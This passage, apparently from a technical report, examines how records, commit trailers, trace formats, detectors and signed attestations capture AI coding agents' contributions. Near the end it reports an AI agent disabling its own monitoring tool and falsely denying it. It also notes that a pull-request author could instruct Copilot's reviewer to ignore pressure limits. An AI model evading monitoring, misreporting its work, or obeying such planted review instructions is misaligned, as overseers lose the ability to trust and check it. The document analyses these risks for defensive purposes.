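Coding agents can produce much larger records because they often send the whole conversation so far with every call to the language model. Suppose a task takes 200 calls and each adds 5 kilobytes. The final conversation is 1,000 kilobytes long, or about 1 megabyte. If the software saves the full prompt each time, the total is:

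```
5 + 10 + 15 + ... + 1,000 = 100,500 kilobytes
```

This is about 100 megabytes for a single task, nearly all of it repetition. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash in each prompt's record would bring the total back to about 1 megabyte plus the references.

Confidentiality is harder to handle. A coding agent's transcript may include unreleased source code, customer data or a password that a program printed by accident. Flowcept's task records can also hold login names, network addresses and everything a program wrote to the screen. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* warns that rules for confidential data often cover only the original data and the published results. Intermediate material, such as a model trained on restricted data, can still reveal some of that data. A transcript that quotes a restricted drawing therefore needs the same access controls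 as the drawing.

Companies often delete transcripts to save space or reduce this risk, sometimes long before anyone needs them. If the pump company kept its transcripts for 90 days and the seal failed after a year, the record would still list the prompts and replies as entities, but nobody could read their text. The company could keep the transcripts of changes that reach a controller for as long as the pump is in service, and delete the rest sooner. It could also remove passwords and customer data from transcripts before storing them. An edited transcript would have a different hash, so the record should list it as a separate entity derived from the original.

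When the company does delete a transcript, it can keep the hash and record the deletion:

```
wasInvalidatedBy(transcript, deleting, 2026-06-04T00:00:00)
wasAssociatedWith(deleting, cleanupProgram, retentionPolicy)
```

The hash cannot restore the text, but an investigator could use it to check whether a copy found on Ana's laptop was unchanged. The two lines also show that a program deleted the transcript under a stated policy, so the investigator would not have to guess whether someone had removed it after the seal failed.

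## How do code repositories mark AI contributions, and how many do the marks miss?

If a company has deleted its coding agent's transcripts, or never saved them, the Git history may be the only evidence that an AI system took part. Git has no field for recording AI involvement. Each commit names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who created the commit. The two can differ, as in the Linux kernel project, where contributors email patches and the maintainer who applies a patch becomes the committer while the contributor remains the author. Git copies both names from its settings without checking them, so a coding agent that runs on Ana's computer with her settings will produce commits with Ana as author and committer.

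Developers put other information in the commit message, often as trailers. A trailer is a line at the end of the message with a label, a colon and a value. In the pump repository, the commit for r1 might look like this:

```
Author:    Ana <ana@pump.example>
Committer: Ana <ana@pump.example>

    Raise pressure limit to 8.0 bar

    Co-authored-by: Coding Agent <agent@vendor.example>
```

Without the last line, the commit would credit the value of 8.0 bar to Ana alone. A commit's hash covers the message as well as the files, so anyone who later adds or removes a trailer creates a different commit.

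The table compares the fields and the common trailers with PROV.

| Field or trailer | What it states | Nearest equivalent in PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Author | This person wrote the change | attribution of the revision |
| Committer | This person created the commit | association with the step that created it |
| Co-authored-by | Somebody or something else shares the authorship | a second attribution |
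| Assisted-by | A tool helped | an association without a role, or use of the tool as an entity |
| Signed-off-by | A person certifies the right to submit the change | a separate entity attributed to that person |

Each of these marks applies to the commit as a whole. If the coding agent wrote one file and Ana wrote another, a Co-authored-by line would not show who wrote which file.

### Why an AI agent may not sign off a kernel patch

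In the Linux kernel, contributors add a Signed-off-by line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

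This rule keeps a person's certification separate from a machine's contribution, as the pump record does with Ben's approval. But a sign-off is plain text, not a digital signature, so a coding agent could type Ana's name after the label. Even if Ana signed off r2 herself, an investigator would know only that she accepted responsibility for submitting it, not whether she had checked the seal's pressure rating.

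### The kernel's Assisted-by line

The rule on sign-offs came with a second rule, on disclosure, which lasted less than a year. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, proposed both in December 2025 in the patch *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merged the policy on 10 February 2026, according to the file's *History log*. The text for Linux 7.1 asked contributors to name the AI tool and the version of its model:

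```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The second line is the documentation's example, and its last two words name code analysis tools. Contributors did not have to list basic tools such as editors and compilers.

In July 2026 Christian Brauner, a maintainer, proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", for large language model. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, records Brauner's objection that the names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. Ted Ts'o agreed that the name should be optional, because some developers might be using unreleased products whose names they could not make public. With this change, nobody could later search the history for commits made with one faulty version of a model.

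In *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement altogether. He repeated the complaint about advertising and added that not everyone followed the rule and that its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that the line was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. He did not need the model's name, only a "signal" that somebody had used an LLM. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, thought one of the biggest reasons for missing lines was that people did not know the rule.

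The developers also disagreed about how much help should count. One participant asked where the threshold lay, and contrasted a patch that an LLM had written in a single attempt with one that a person had then reviewed carefully. Brauner quoted some joking labels for different degrees of use, from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". He preferred to let each part of the kernel set its own rule. Konstantin Ryabitsev had already tried a practical version, in which the coding agent lists what it did:

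```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

The words in brackets serve the same purpose as roles in PROV. A reviewer would learn from them that the LLM had written the tests as well as the code, so both might reflect the same misunderstanding.

At least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by lines from patches before applying them. Corbet said this seemed to undermine the policy, and asked whether the shorter wording would be enough to stop it. When a maintainer removes the line, the contributor's disclosure remains in the emailed patch but not in Git, so anyone who studies only the Git history will count the commit as unmarked.

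The documentation had adopted "Assisted-by: LLM" by early September. In October Levin proposed removing the requirement, which he had introduced. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports the figures behind the proposal. About 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate had the line, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors did not know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported its removal.

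*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) described the maintainers' decision as made, but Linuxiac cautioned a day later that nobody had yet merged the change. By early November, the published documentation no longer contained the section on attribution. It still bans sign-offs by AI agents, and its bug-fixing instructions, which had told AI assistants to add an Assisted-by line, now tell them only to leave out the sign-off.

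The kernel project has dropped the marker but still asks contributors to disclose their use of code-generating tools. During the July debate, Laurent Pinchart pointed out that this request appears in a separate document on generated content, which Levin's proposal left unchanged. In the discussion quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers favoured putting the disclosure in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers then have the information when they need it, but it stays out of the commit history.

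LPAR, a critical blog, objects that when somebody finds a serious defect, it will be hard to tell whether LLM-generated code caused it. The objection has some merit, since an investigator will have to find the right email and match it to the commit. But the old marker was not a reliable way to tell either, because so many uses went unmarked that a commit without the line might still have come from an LLM.

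### The case for adding no AI notes

Some developers think contributors should own everything they submit and add no notes about AI. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that open-source projects can copy, requires contributors to test, understand and take responsibility for every change. Projects that adopt it promise not to ask which tools contributors used on their own machines. It also forbids notes about AI tools, and projects may automatically close any submission that contains one. The reasoning is that disclosure cannot make an unacceptable contribution acceptable.

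Torvalds made a related argument in the October debate, but against bans on AI tools rather than against disclosure. He wanted developers to understand their code whatever tools they used, and sarcastically suggested that opponents of AI should also ban compilers.

Few policies seem to forbid or dismiss disclosure. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found rules on AI contributions in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. Of these 118, 60 required disclosure and 88 required a human to oversee the contribution. Only four explicitly made disclosure unnecessary, including the database project ClickHouse, which compares AI to a keyboard. The count of 60 is slightly too high, because it includes at least one project, Electron, whose policy only encourages disclosure. Some rules ask for disclosure of "significant" or "meaningful" AI use without defining either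 word.

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software on many computers. Its policy, as cited by one kernel developer, requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but forbids them to list an AI tool as a co-author or add an Assisted-by line.

Responsibility for code and its origin are different facts, and a record can include both. Supporters of full ownership are right that a marker does not show whether the contributor understood the code, and that using AI should not reduce anyone's responsibility. But the comparison with compilers supports keeping records. In Koch's scheme for approving firmware, a new compiler makes the old tests out of date, and engineers can apply that rule only if they know which compiler they used. Likewise, if AI notes were banned, the pump company could not find the commits made with a faulty version of its coding agent. Closing submissions because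 they disclose AI use also gives contributors a reason to hide it.

### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a more detailed alternative to a commit marker because it records the origin of individual lines. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published version 0.1.0 in January as a request for comments. The format's basic unit is the trace record, a small structured file that lists source files, the conversations with an AI tool that contributed to each file, and the ranges of lines that each conversation produced. A range can include a content hash, computed from its lines, to help a program find them again if somebody moves them.

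Every range can have one of four contributor types:

| Type | Cursor's definition |
|---|---|
| human | a human developer wrote the code directly |
| ai | AI generated the code |
| mixed | a human edited AI output, or AI edited human code |
| unknown | nobody can determine the origin |

To find the origin of the line with the pressure limit, an investigator would:

1. Run Git's "blame" command, which finds the commit that last changed the line.
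2. Look up the trace record for that commit and file.
3. Find the range that contains the line, and read its contributor type and model.

Most of the format translates easily into PROV:

| Agent Trace | PROV |
|---|---|
| trace record | a bundle |
| tool that generated the record | the PROV agent to which the bundle is attributed |
| revision | an entity |
| range of lines | a smaller entity within that revision |
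| conversation | an activity; its saved transcript is an entity |
| contributor of type "ai" | a SoftwareAgent, with the model as an entity |
| contributor of type "human" | a Person, but without a name |

The gap in the last row is serious for anyone who wants to know who was responsible. A contributor record has fields for a type and a model identifier but none for a person's identity, so the investigator would have to take the name from Git's author field.

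Many details are optional in Cursor's specification. A minimal valid record gives a file, a range and the type "ai", but no model, content hash or revision. Line numbers refer to positions in the recorded revision, so they soon become useless without one. The specification also has a small error. Its validation rule accepts only two-part version numbers, such as "0.1", but its examples use "0.1.0", so a program that applied the rule strictly would reject them.

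### What "mixed" hides in the pump case

Suppose the pressure limit is on line 12 of a file called limits.c, and the company's editor creates a trace record for r2. The main part might be:

```
"vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "<hash of r2>" },
"files": [{
  "path": "limits.c",
  "conversations": [{
    "contributor": { "type": "mixed", "model_id": "vendor/model-1" },
    "ranges": [{ "start_line": 12, "end_line": 12 }]
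  }]
}]
```

This is correct, because Ana edited the coding agent's output. But the same record would also fit quite different histories:

| What happened to line 12 | Who chose 7.5 bar? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent wrote 8.0; Ana rejected it and wrote 7.5 | Ana | mixed |
| The coding agent wrote 7.5; Ana corrected a spelling mistake in the comment beside it | the coding agent | mixed |
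| Ana wrote 8.0; the coding agent changed it to 7.5 | the coding agent | mixed |

"Mixed" shows that a person and a machine both affected the line, but not that the person overrode the machine. An investigator could not tell from it whether a human had judged 7.5 bar to be safe. The specification does not define how much editing turns one type into another, so another tool might label the same line "human" because Ana typed the number.

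Separate records for r1 and r2 would help. The record for r1 would have the type "ai", and comparing the two revisions would show the change from 8.0 to 7.5 bar. This works only if the company keeps both commits. Many teams "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one. The main branch would then show a single change from 6.0 to 7.5 bar, without the rejected value of 8.0. Even with both commits, Ana's reason would be missing unless she had written it in the commit message.

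Agent Trace has no field for an approval either. It defines a contributor as whoever produced a piece of code, so the record leaves out Ben, who reviewed r2 without changing it. The company could store a link to Ben's approval in the format's extra metadata, but other companies' tools would not be able to interpret it. The company would do better to use Agent Trace for where lines came from and a separate record, such as the one in PROV, for decisions.

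Rebasing, which moves a branch onto a different starting point, gives its commits new hashes, so a trace record that refers to an old hash no longer matches anything on the branch. Cursor's specification leaves rebases and merges to tool builders. Content hashes can help find the lines again, but only if nobody has changed the text. Cursor also supports Jujutsu, a version control system in which a change keeps its identifier when somebody rebases or amends it. This avoids the broken link, but if Ana amended the change to replace 8.0 bar with 7.5 bar, the identifier would stay the same and the coding agent's old trace record would appear to describe her new value.

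### Precision and coverage

Accurate markers can still understate how much AI a project uses. Precision is the share of marked commits that involved an AI tool, and coverage is the share of AI-assisted commits that are marked. Suppose the pump company made 100 commits with AI help, marked 20 of them, and mistakenly marked one commit made without AI. Precision would be 20 out of 21, or about 95%, but coverage would be 20%.

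Precision is probably high for most markers, because people have little reason to claim help from a tool they did not use. The main exception is software that adds the marker automatically. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that the editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming GitHub's Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases, so a sudden rise in Copilot markers might reflect a new setting rather than more use of AI. Users can also replace Claude Code's marker with any text, and users or administrators can turn off Cursor's.

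Coverage is much harder to measure, because a researcher has to know about the uses that nobody marked. Most studies can report only the share of all commits or pull requests that have a marker. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, measured this share for 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific Python projects. They searched commit attribution lines and pull request text from January to September 2026, after removing project template text so that a question such as "Did you use AI?" would not count as a disclosure.

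| Median share with an AI disclosure | Quantum projects | Other scientific Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 0.43% | 4.56% |
| Commits | 0.57% | 1.54% |

The tenfold difference in pull requests does not show that the second group used ten times as much AI. All eight of its projects had templates that asked contributors to disclose AI use, compared with three of the 11 quantum projects. Individual habits also affect the number of disclosures. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 had a disclosure, and a single maintainer had written 1,107 of the project's 1,145 disclosing commits. If that maintainer had turned the marker off, the project would have appeared to use hardly any AI.

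Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. Their survey of people who work with quantum software supports this, as 715 of the 917 (78%) who answered a question about AI said they used it for quantum tasks. The two results are not directly comparable, because those tasks included reading papers and the respondents may not have contributed to the 11 projects. Still, with AI use so common among respondents, it would be surprising if fewer than one pull request in 200 involved it.

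### A project where agents wrote all the code

"Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE" (Lu, Deng et al., 2026) describes a rare case in which the extent of AI use is known. MIP* = RE is a result about what a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. The researchers had AI agents translate the proof of one of its core theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work took 63 days, and the agents generated all 126,367 lines of Lean. People set the goals, decided what to do when the published proof and the Lean version disagreed, and inspected the final definitions.

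In a project like this, we can directly measure how many AI contributions the markers miss. Any commit that added Lean code to the finished library contains AI work, so each one without a marker is an AI contribution that the markers missed. The development history is public, so anyone can count these commits.

The result would not show how many markers are missing elsewhere, because researchers rarely have such a clear statement of authorship to check the markers against. The statement also covers the library as a whole, so it does not identify which agent or model wrote a particular line.

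### Recognising unmarked AI work by its style

If markers are missing, a program might still recognise an AI agent's work from the way the agent writes. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested this on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents and 6,618 that a public dataset labelled as human. Ghaleb first removed the agents' markers, links and names, so the detector had to rely on what remained in the title, description, commit messages and code, and on features such as the number of files changed.

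The detector told the agents apart well, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found. This score gives more weight to the common agents, and the average with all five weighted equally was 0.84. In a version that used only text, restoring the markers raised the score from 0.947 to 0.973. The code itself contributed very little, but the agents had other recognisable habits. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and Codex wrote short descriptions.

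Separating AI from human pull requests was harder, with an F1 score of 0.89 on a sample with equal numbers of each. Ghaleb also found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled "human" contained text disclosing an AI agent's help. The dataset's labels were based on the submitting account, and these agents had worked under people's accounts, as Ana's does.

Horikawa and colleagues ran a more demanding test on single commits. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, including about 170,000 with markers from five coding agents between June 2025 and August 2026. They hid the markers, trained several detectors on some repositories and tested them on others. The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, which means it would rank a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time.

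Precision, however, was at most 0.332, so at least two out of three flagged commits were labelled human. It was low because marked agent commits made up only 5.9% of the test data. For example, if a detector checked 1,000 commits, found 35 of the 59 marked agent commits and wrongly flagged only 71 of the other 941, its precision would be 35 out of 106, or 33%. Ghaleb's balanced sample avoided this problem, which is one reason the two studies seem to disagree about how well detection works.

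The true precision could be higher than 0.332, because some "false alarms" may be AI commits that nobody marked. Horikawa and colleagues define a human commit as one without a recognised AI marker, and acknowledge that this does not prove a human wrote it. They also left out OpenAI's Codex, which produced 65% of the agent pull requests in Ghaleb's data, because their rules could not identify its commits. Researchers cannot measure how often even a better detector is right about unmarked commits, because they lack a reliable record of who wrote them.

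### Why a detector cannot replace a record

The clues that detectors use can change quickly. In Horikawa and colleagues' study, most of the signal came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human, so a developer could hide much of the evidence by asking for shorter messages. One detector's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer commits contained a standard template. With one method, a detector trained without any Claude Code commits had an AUC of 0.524 when tested on them, barely better than chance.

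A perfect detector might show an investigator that an AI agent wrote r1, but it could not recover Ana's request, her reason for rejecting 8.0 bar or the evidence that Ben saw. Horikawa and colleagues suggest using detectors to choose which commits people should examine first, and recommend that coding tools record their involvement when they make the commit.

They also describe a dispute that shows the limits of judging code by its appearance. A contributor to an open-source media player submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that AI had only helped to autocomplete code. The commits had no AI markers, and the available evidence could not show who was right.

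## What do signatures and attestations prove?

A commit marker is plain text, so anyone can add, change or omit one. An attestation is a signed statement about an output or about a step that produced it, and its signature reveals any later change. If the code-hosting site attests that Ben approved r2, changing the name, the decision or the revision invalidates the signature. But the signature doesn't prove that the statement was true when the site signed it, or that Ben himself was using the account.

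### How a signed attestation works

Making and checking an attestation of Ben's approval takes four steps:

1. The code-hosting site computes the hash of r2.
2. The site writes a statement containing this hash and a claim about r2, for example that Ben approved it under version 3 of the review policy.
3. The site signs the whole statement with its secret key.
4. Anyone who receives r2 with the attestation computes the hash of their own copy, compares it with the hash in the statement, and uses the site's public key to check the signature.

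The site has to sign the hash and the claim together. If it signed only the words "Ben approved this", somebody could attach them to r1.

Many tools write such statements in a format from in-toto, an open-source framework for securing the steps of software production. The format calls the output the "subject" and the claim the "predicate". Slightly simplified, the statement about r2 would be:

```
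subject:         git commit <hash of r2>
predicate type:  code review
predicate:       reviewer   Ben
                 decision   approve
                 policy     review policy, version 3
```

The check in step 4 fails if the received copy is r1, because the hashes differ. It also fails if somebody has changed "reject" to "approve", because the signature no longer matches the text. But the coding agent could write the same statement and sign it with its own key, and the signature would be mathematically valid. The verifier therefore needs a list of which keys to accept for each kind of claim, such as the site's key for reviews and the test program's key for test results.

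### Logs that reveal later changes

A signature protects a single statement. To protect a sequence of them, each entry in a log can include the hash of the entry before it. With hashes shortened to four characters, a log of the pump change might be:

```
1  coding agent proposes r1       previous: none   hash: 4c1e
2  Ana rejects r1 and writes r2   previous: 4c1e   hash: 90ab
3  Ben approves r2                previous: 90ab   hash: e772
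```

Suppose somebody changes entry 2 to "Ana accepts r1". The hash of entry 2 is no longer 90ab, but entry 3 still contains 90ab, and the mismatch exposes the change. A forger could also put the new hash into entry 3 and recompute entry 3's hash. The log would be consistent again, but it would no longer end in e772, so anyone who had saved that value would notice.

The saved hash has to be somewhere the forger cannot reach. If the only copy is on the same server as the log, an administrator could rewrite both. The company could instead send the latest hash to a customer every evening. This would also give some protection against backdating. If the customer received e772 on Friday, Ben's approval existed by Friday, whatever time the entry gives.

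Deleting the newest entries is harder to detect than changing old ones. If entry 3 is deleted, the first two entries still fit together, and only someone who had seen e772 would know there had been a third.

Git links its commits in the same way. *Source*, part of the security standard Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), notes that removing one Git revision changes the identifier of every revision built on it. The standard allows such removals only for legal or privacy reasons, and recommends that they require an administrator and at least one other authorised person.

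### Unaltered, from a given key, true and complete

A reader can want four different things from a record, and a signature secures only the first two.

| Property | Does a signature secure it? | How the record of Ben's review could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | Yes | Somebody changes "reject" to "approve" after the review |
| It came from a given key | Yes | The coding agent signs a statement and passes it off as the site's |
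| It is true | No | A colleague approved r2 on Ben's unlocked computer |
| It is complete | No | Ben first rejected r2 by telephone, and nobody recorded it |

Linked hashes can show that nobody has removed an entry from the middle of the log, but they cannot show that the log has an entry for every event.

In-toto offers another partial check on completeness. According to a post by its maintainers on the SLSA blog, it defines both a format for attestations and a way to verify them. The project owner signs a "layout", which lists the expected steps, the keys that may sign for each step, and the files that should pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record of it that includes hashes of its input and output files. A verifier confirms that every listed step has a record signed with a permitted key, and that each step received the files that the previous one produced.

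If the pump company's layout included testing, a release without a signed test record would fail verification. PROV's validity check would not detect this omission. But in-toto can detect a missing step only if the owner listed it. The record also uses a key to identify whoever performed a step, so the company must know who or what can use that key.

### SLSA's levels for source code

SLSA sets levels of assurance for software production, so a customer can ask for a level instead of inspecting a supplier's whole process. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a "source track" covering how people write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025). Each level includes the requirements of the ones below it.

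| Source level | Main requirement | In the pump repository |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system | r0, r1 and r2 are separate, identifiable revisions |
| 2 | Preserve the history and issue provenance for each new revision | the site attests who updated the main branch, and when |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own technical rules | nobody can merge r2 until the tests pass |
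| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change on protected branches | Ana submits r2 and Ben reviews it |

At level 2 and above, the code-hosting system must create the provenance when the branch changes, so a company cannot reconstruct it afterward for an audit. A claim about a rule also covers only a particular revision and those after it. If an administrator turned off required reviews for one urgent merge, the company would have to restart its claim from a later revision.

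The two people at level 4 can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Both must agree to the final revision, so any edit made during review needs review too. An approval applies to one context, such as a particular branch, so moving approved code elsewhere generally requires another review.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A trusted robot is automation that the organisation has authorised for explicitly defined contexts, and its "identity and codebase cannot be unilaterally influenced". The standard's examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, and programs that move code between repositories.

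A coding agent fits SLSA's definition of a trusted robot poorly. The definition covers the robot's code and identity but doesn't mention its instructions. That omission matters little for a program with a fixed task, but a coding agent follows written requests, so Ana can change its behaviour with a sentence in hers, even if she can't change its program or account.

The distinction matters because an organisation may give a trusted robot a permanent exception to rules, including the one requiring two-party review. A company could apparently classify its coding agent as a trusted robot, exempt it from review and still claim level 4. A customer therefore couldn't assume from "level 4" that two people had agreed to every change.

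The customer would probably not see the exception. SLSA standardises a summary attestation, which gives the revision's hash, the verifier, the policy, the result and the level. The specification's list of source levels for this summary stops at 3, apparently by oversight. SLSA leaves the format of the detailed evidence, such as who reviewed what, to each code-hosting system. An investigator who wants Ben's name and reason therefore needs the underlying record.

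A pre-release SLSA working draft separately defined proposing, reviewing, approving and submitting a change, with approval meaning that an "actor" endorses it. Version 1.2's source page omits those definitions, but a company can still record these acts as separate activities in PROV.

### When Copilot's approval counts

GitHub's rules distinguish between people and software differently from SLSA's. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, can write a change as a coding agent or review someone else's. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviews are comments by default and do not count as approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to use a setting, still in public preview, that lets Copilot's approvals count towards the number a repository requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). They can limit this to certain files, and GitHub cancels Copilot's approval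 if somebody adds new commits.

If Ana asks Copilot to write a change, however, her approval of its pull request does not count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Another reviewer has to approve it.

Suppose the pump company requires one approval, turns on approvals by Copilot and has not given Copilot a trusted robot's exception under SLSA:

| Who wrote the change | Who approved it | Does GitHub count the approval? | Does it meet SLSA's two-person rule? |
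|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Yes | Yes |
| Ana | Copilot | Yes | No |
| Copilot, at Ana's request | Ana | No | No |
| Copilot, at Ana's request | Ben | Yes | Only if Ana reviews it too |

The second and third rows each involve one person and one AI system, but GitHub counts the approval only when the person is the author. The rule on Copilot's pull requests stops Ana from releasing AI-written code on her own approval, but the new setting lets her release her own code without any other person seeing it.

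GitHub can apply the stricter rule because Copilot opens pull requests under its own identity. If Ana ran another coding agent on her computer with her own account, GitHub would attribute the agent's change to Ana. Copilot could then approve it, which would meet the approval requirement even though no human had read the code.

In August, GitHub (2026) also extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The announcement of countable approvals does not specify whether Copilot's approvals count on its own pull requests. A company that wants an independent check should test this before relying on the setting.

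The author of a change can also have some influence over Copilot's review of it, because Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review. GitHub explains this as a way to test new instructions before merging them. An author could therefore instruct Copilot, in the same pull request, to ignore pressure limits. Copilot might not comply, but a human reviewer would not normally receive instructions from the code's author about what to overlook. A careful company would require a person to approve any change to the instruction files.

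Whatever the company decides, its records should attribute Copilot's approvals to a SoftwareAgent. The earlier search for installations without a person's approval would then list those that only Copilot approved. Counting approvals alone would not distinguish Copilot's from Ben's.

### A signed chain from a person to an AI agent

In larger systems, one AI agent often passes work to another, so the agent that changes a file may never have received instructions directly from a person. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a protocol for this case, Human Delegation Provenance (HDP), which attaches a signed token to the task. The token records who authorised the task and what they authorised. It gains an entry, called a hop, each time an agent takes over part of the work.

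For the pump, a simplified token might contain:

```
session:     S-114, expires after 24 hours
principal:   Ana
scope:       intent "raise the pump's pressure limit"
             tools: editor, test runner; network access: no
chain:       1  planning agent   "divide up the task"
             2  coding agent     "edit limits.c"
signature:   <over the session, principal and scope>
```

The issuer, which is the software that creates the token, signs the first part before any agent starts. Each hop has its own signature, which covers the issuer's signature, all earlier hops and the hop itself. If somebody later changed hop 1, the signatures on hops 1 and 2 would both fail.

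An agent that receives the token makes seven checks:

1. Is this a supported version of the protocol?
2. Is the token still within its expiry time?
3. Is the signature on the original authorisation valid?
4. Are the hops numbered without gaps or duplicates?
5. Is the signature on each hop valid?
6. Is the number of hops within any limit that the token sets?
7. Does the session match the current one?

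The checks need only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time, so they work offline. Dalugoda estimates that checking ten hops takes less than two milliseconds.

HDP addresses a real gap, since a survey that Dalugoda cites found that only one of 30 AI agent systems in use signed its requests cryptographically. But it is an early proposal, which Dalugoda submitted as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Dalugoda works at Helixar, the company that publishes the HDP software. The paper analyses the protocol's design but does not report a trial in a working organisation.

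In its first version, the issuer's key signs every hop. As Dalugoda acknowledges, a hop therefore proves that somebody recorded it with that key, not that the named agent produced it. If agents could use the key directly to add their own hops, a compromised agent could invent hops by other agents or create a new token in Ana's name. A separate signing service would reduce this risk if it checked which agent was asking.

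Like the log of the pump change, the chain is also weak at its end. If an agent removed hop 2 and passed on the rest, hop 1 would still verify because its signature does not cover anything later. A verifier could detect the removal only by comparing the chain with another copy.

HDP also does not enforce the scope it records. If Ana's token forbids network access, other software has to block the network. An agent can also describe its action misleadingly in a genuine hop, for example by writing "edit limits.c" when it has changed the alarm threshold as well, and the signature would preserve that description exactly.

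Even a perfect token would prove little about what Ana understood. The intent is a free-form sentence, and "raise the pump's pressure limit" would cover both 7.5 and 8.0 bar. She might have written it carefully or accepted a sentence that software suggested. As with the approval of a plan, she authorises the work before seeing the result. The protocol allows a credential showing that the principal is human, but this would not show that she had read the scope. The issuer signs the token, so the signature is evidence that the issuer's software named Ana, and that identification is reliable only if the software confirmed that she was there.

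### Valid attestations on harmful packages

A key or account stands for a person or organisation only if nobody and nothing else can use it. In May 2026, for example, attackers published 84 harmful package versions under TanStack's own identity on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. TanStack is an open-source project that makes software for building websites. The attackers published all 84 versions in about six minutes, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*.

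The attackers did not need a developer's password. SLSA (2026) describes three steps:

1. They opened a pull request from their own copy of the repository. A badly configured automatic job ran their code with the trusted repository's permissions.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of files that other jobs reuse to save time.
3. The project's release job later loaded the altered files. The attackers' code read a short-lived identity credential from the job's memory and used it to publish the packages.

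The signing service accepted the credential because it was genuine. The attestations were unaltered and came from the expected identity, and their statements were accurate, including the names of the repository, the release job and the platform that ran it. But they looked the same as attestations on legitimate packages, so users could not have detected the planted code from them. A user who inferred that TanStack's developers had intended these releases would have been wrong.

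The SLSA project says that npm's provenance meets level 2 of SLSA's separate track for builds (the automated steps that turn source code into a finished package), not level 3 as some reports claimed. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires the platform to stop one build from tampering with another's cache and to keep its signing secrets out of reach of the build. The project argues that a platform meeting those requirements would have prevented this attack.

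That argument is convincing for the cache, but the project has an interest in defending its standard, and it acknowledges that level 3 has limits. On GitHub, developers can reach the level by using a shared release procedure that somebody else controls, and users then have to trust that party. Isolation also cannot show that the source code is harmless.

A rule requiring the expected repository and release job would have accepted the harmful packages, because both were correct. Evidence from outside the attestations was more useful. Both release jobs that published harmful packages ended with the status "failed", so an alert for packages published by failed jobs could have exposed the attack within minutes. An independent group could also build the package from the same source on its own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives an identical result, a difference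 between the two packages would reveal the planted code.

The same problem arises inside a company when a coding agent can use a person's signing key or, as in the audit mentioned earlier, their account. If Ana's key is in a file on her computer and the agent can run commands there, her signature shows only that the key was available, not that she decided to sign. A hardware key that requires a touch for each signature would stop software from signing alone, but Ana could still touch it without reading what she was signing.

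### Records that an AI agent writes about itself

Suppose the coding agent writes "all tests passed, no other files changed" and signs the statement with a key that only it can use. An investigator can be confident that the agent made the statement, but has no evidence beyond the statement itself that the tests passed. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had removed a monitoring tool from a program and then falsely told the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A signature on that denial would have confirmed only that it came from the agent. One case does not show how often this happens.

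An AI agent's account of its own work is therefore weak evidence for any fact that the agent could have misstated. It is still useful as a list of things to check. For example, a reviewer can compare the agent's claim about other files with the diff that Git computes from the content of two revisions.

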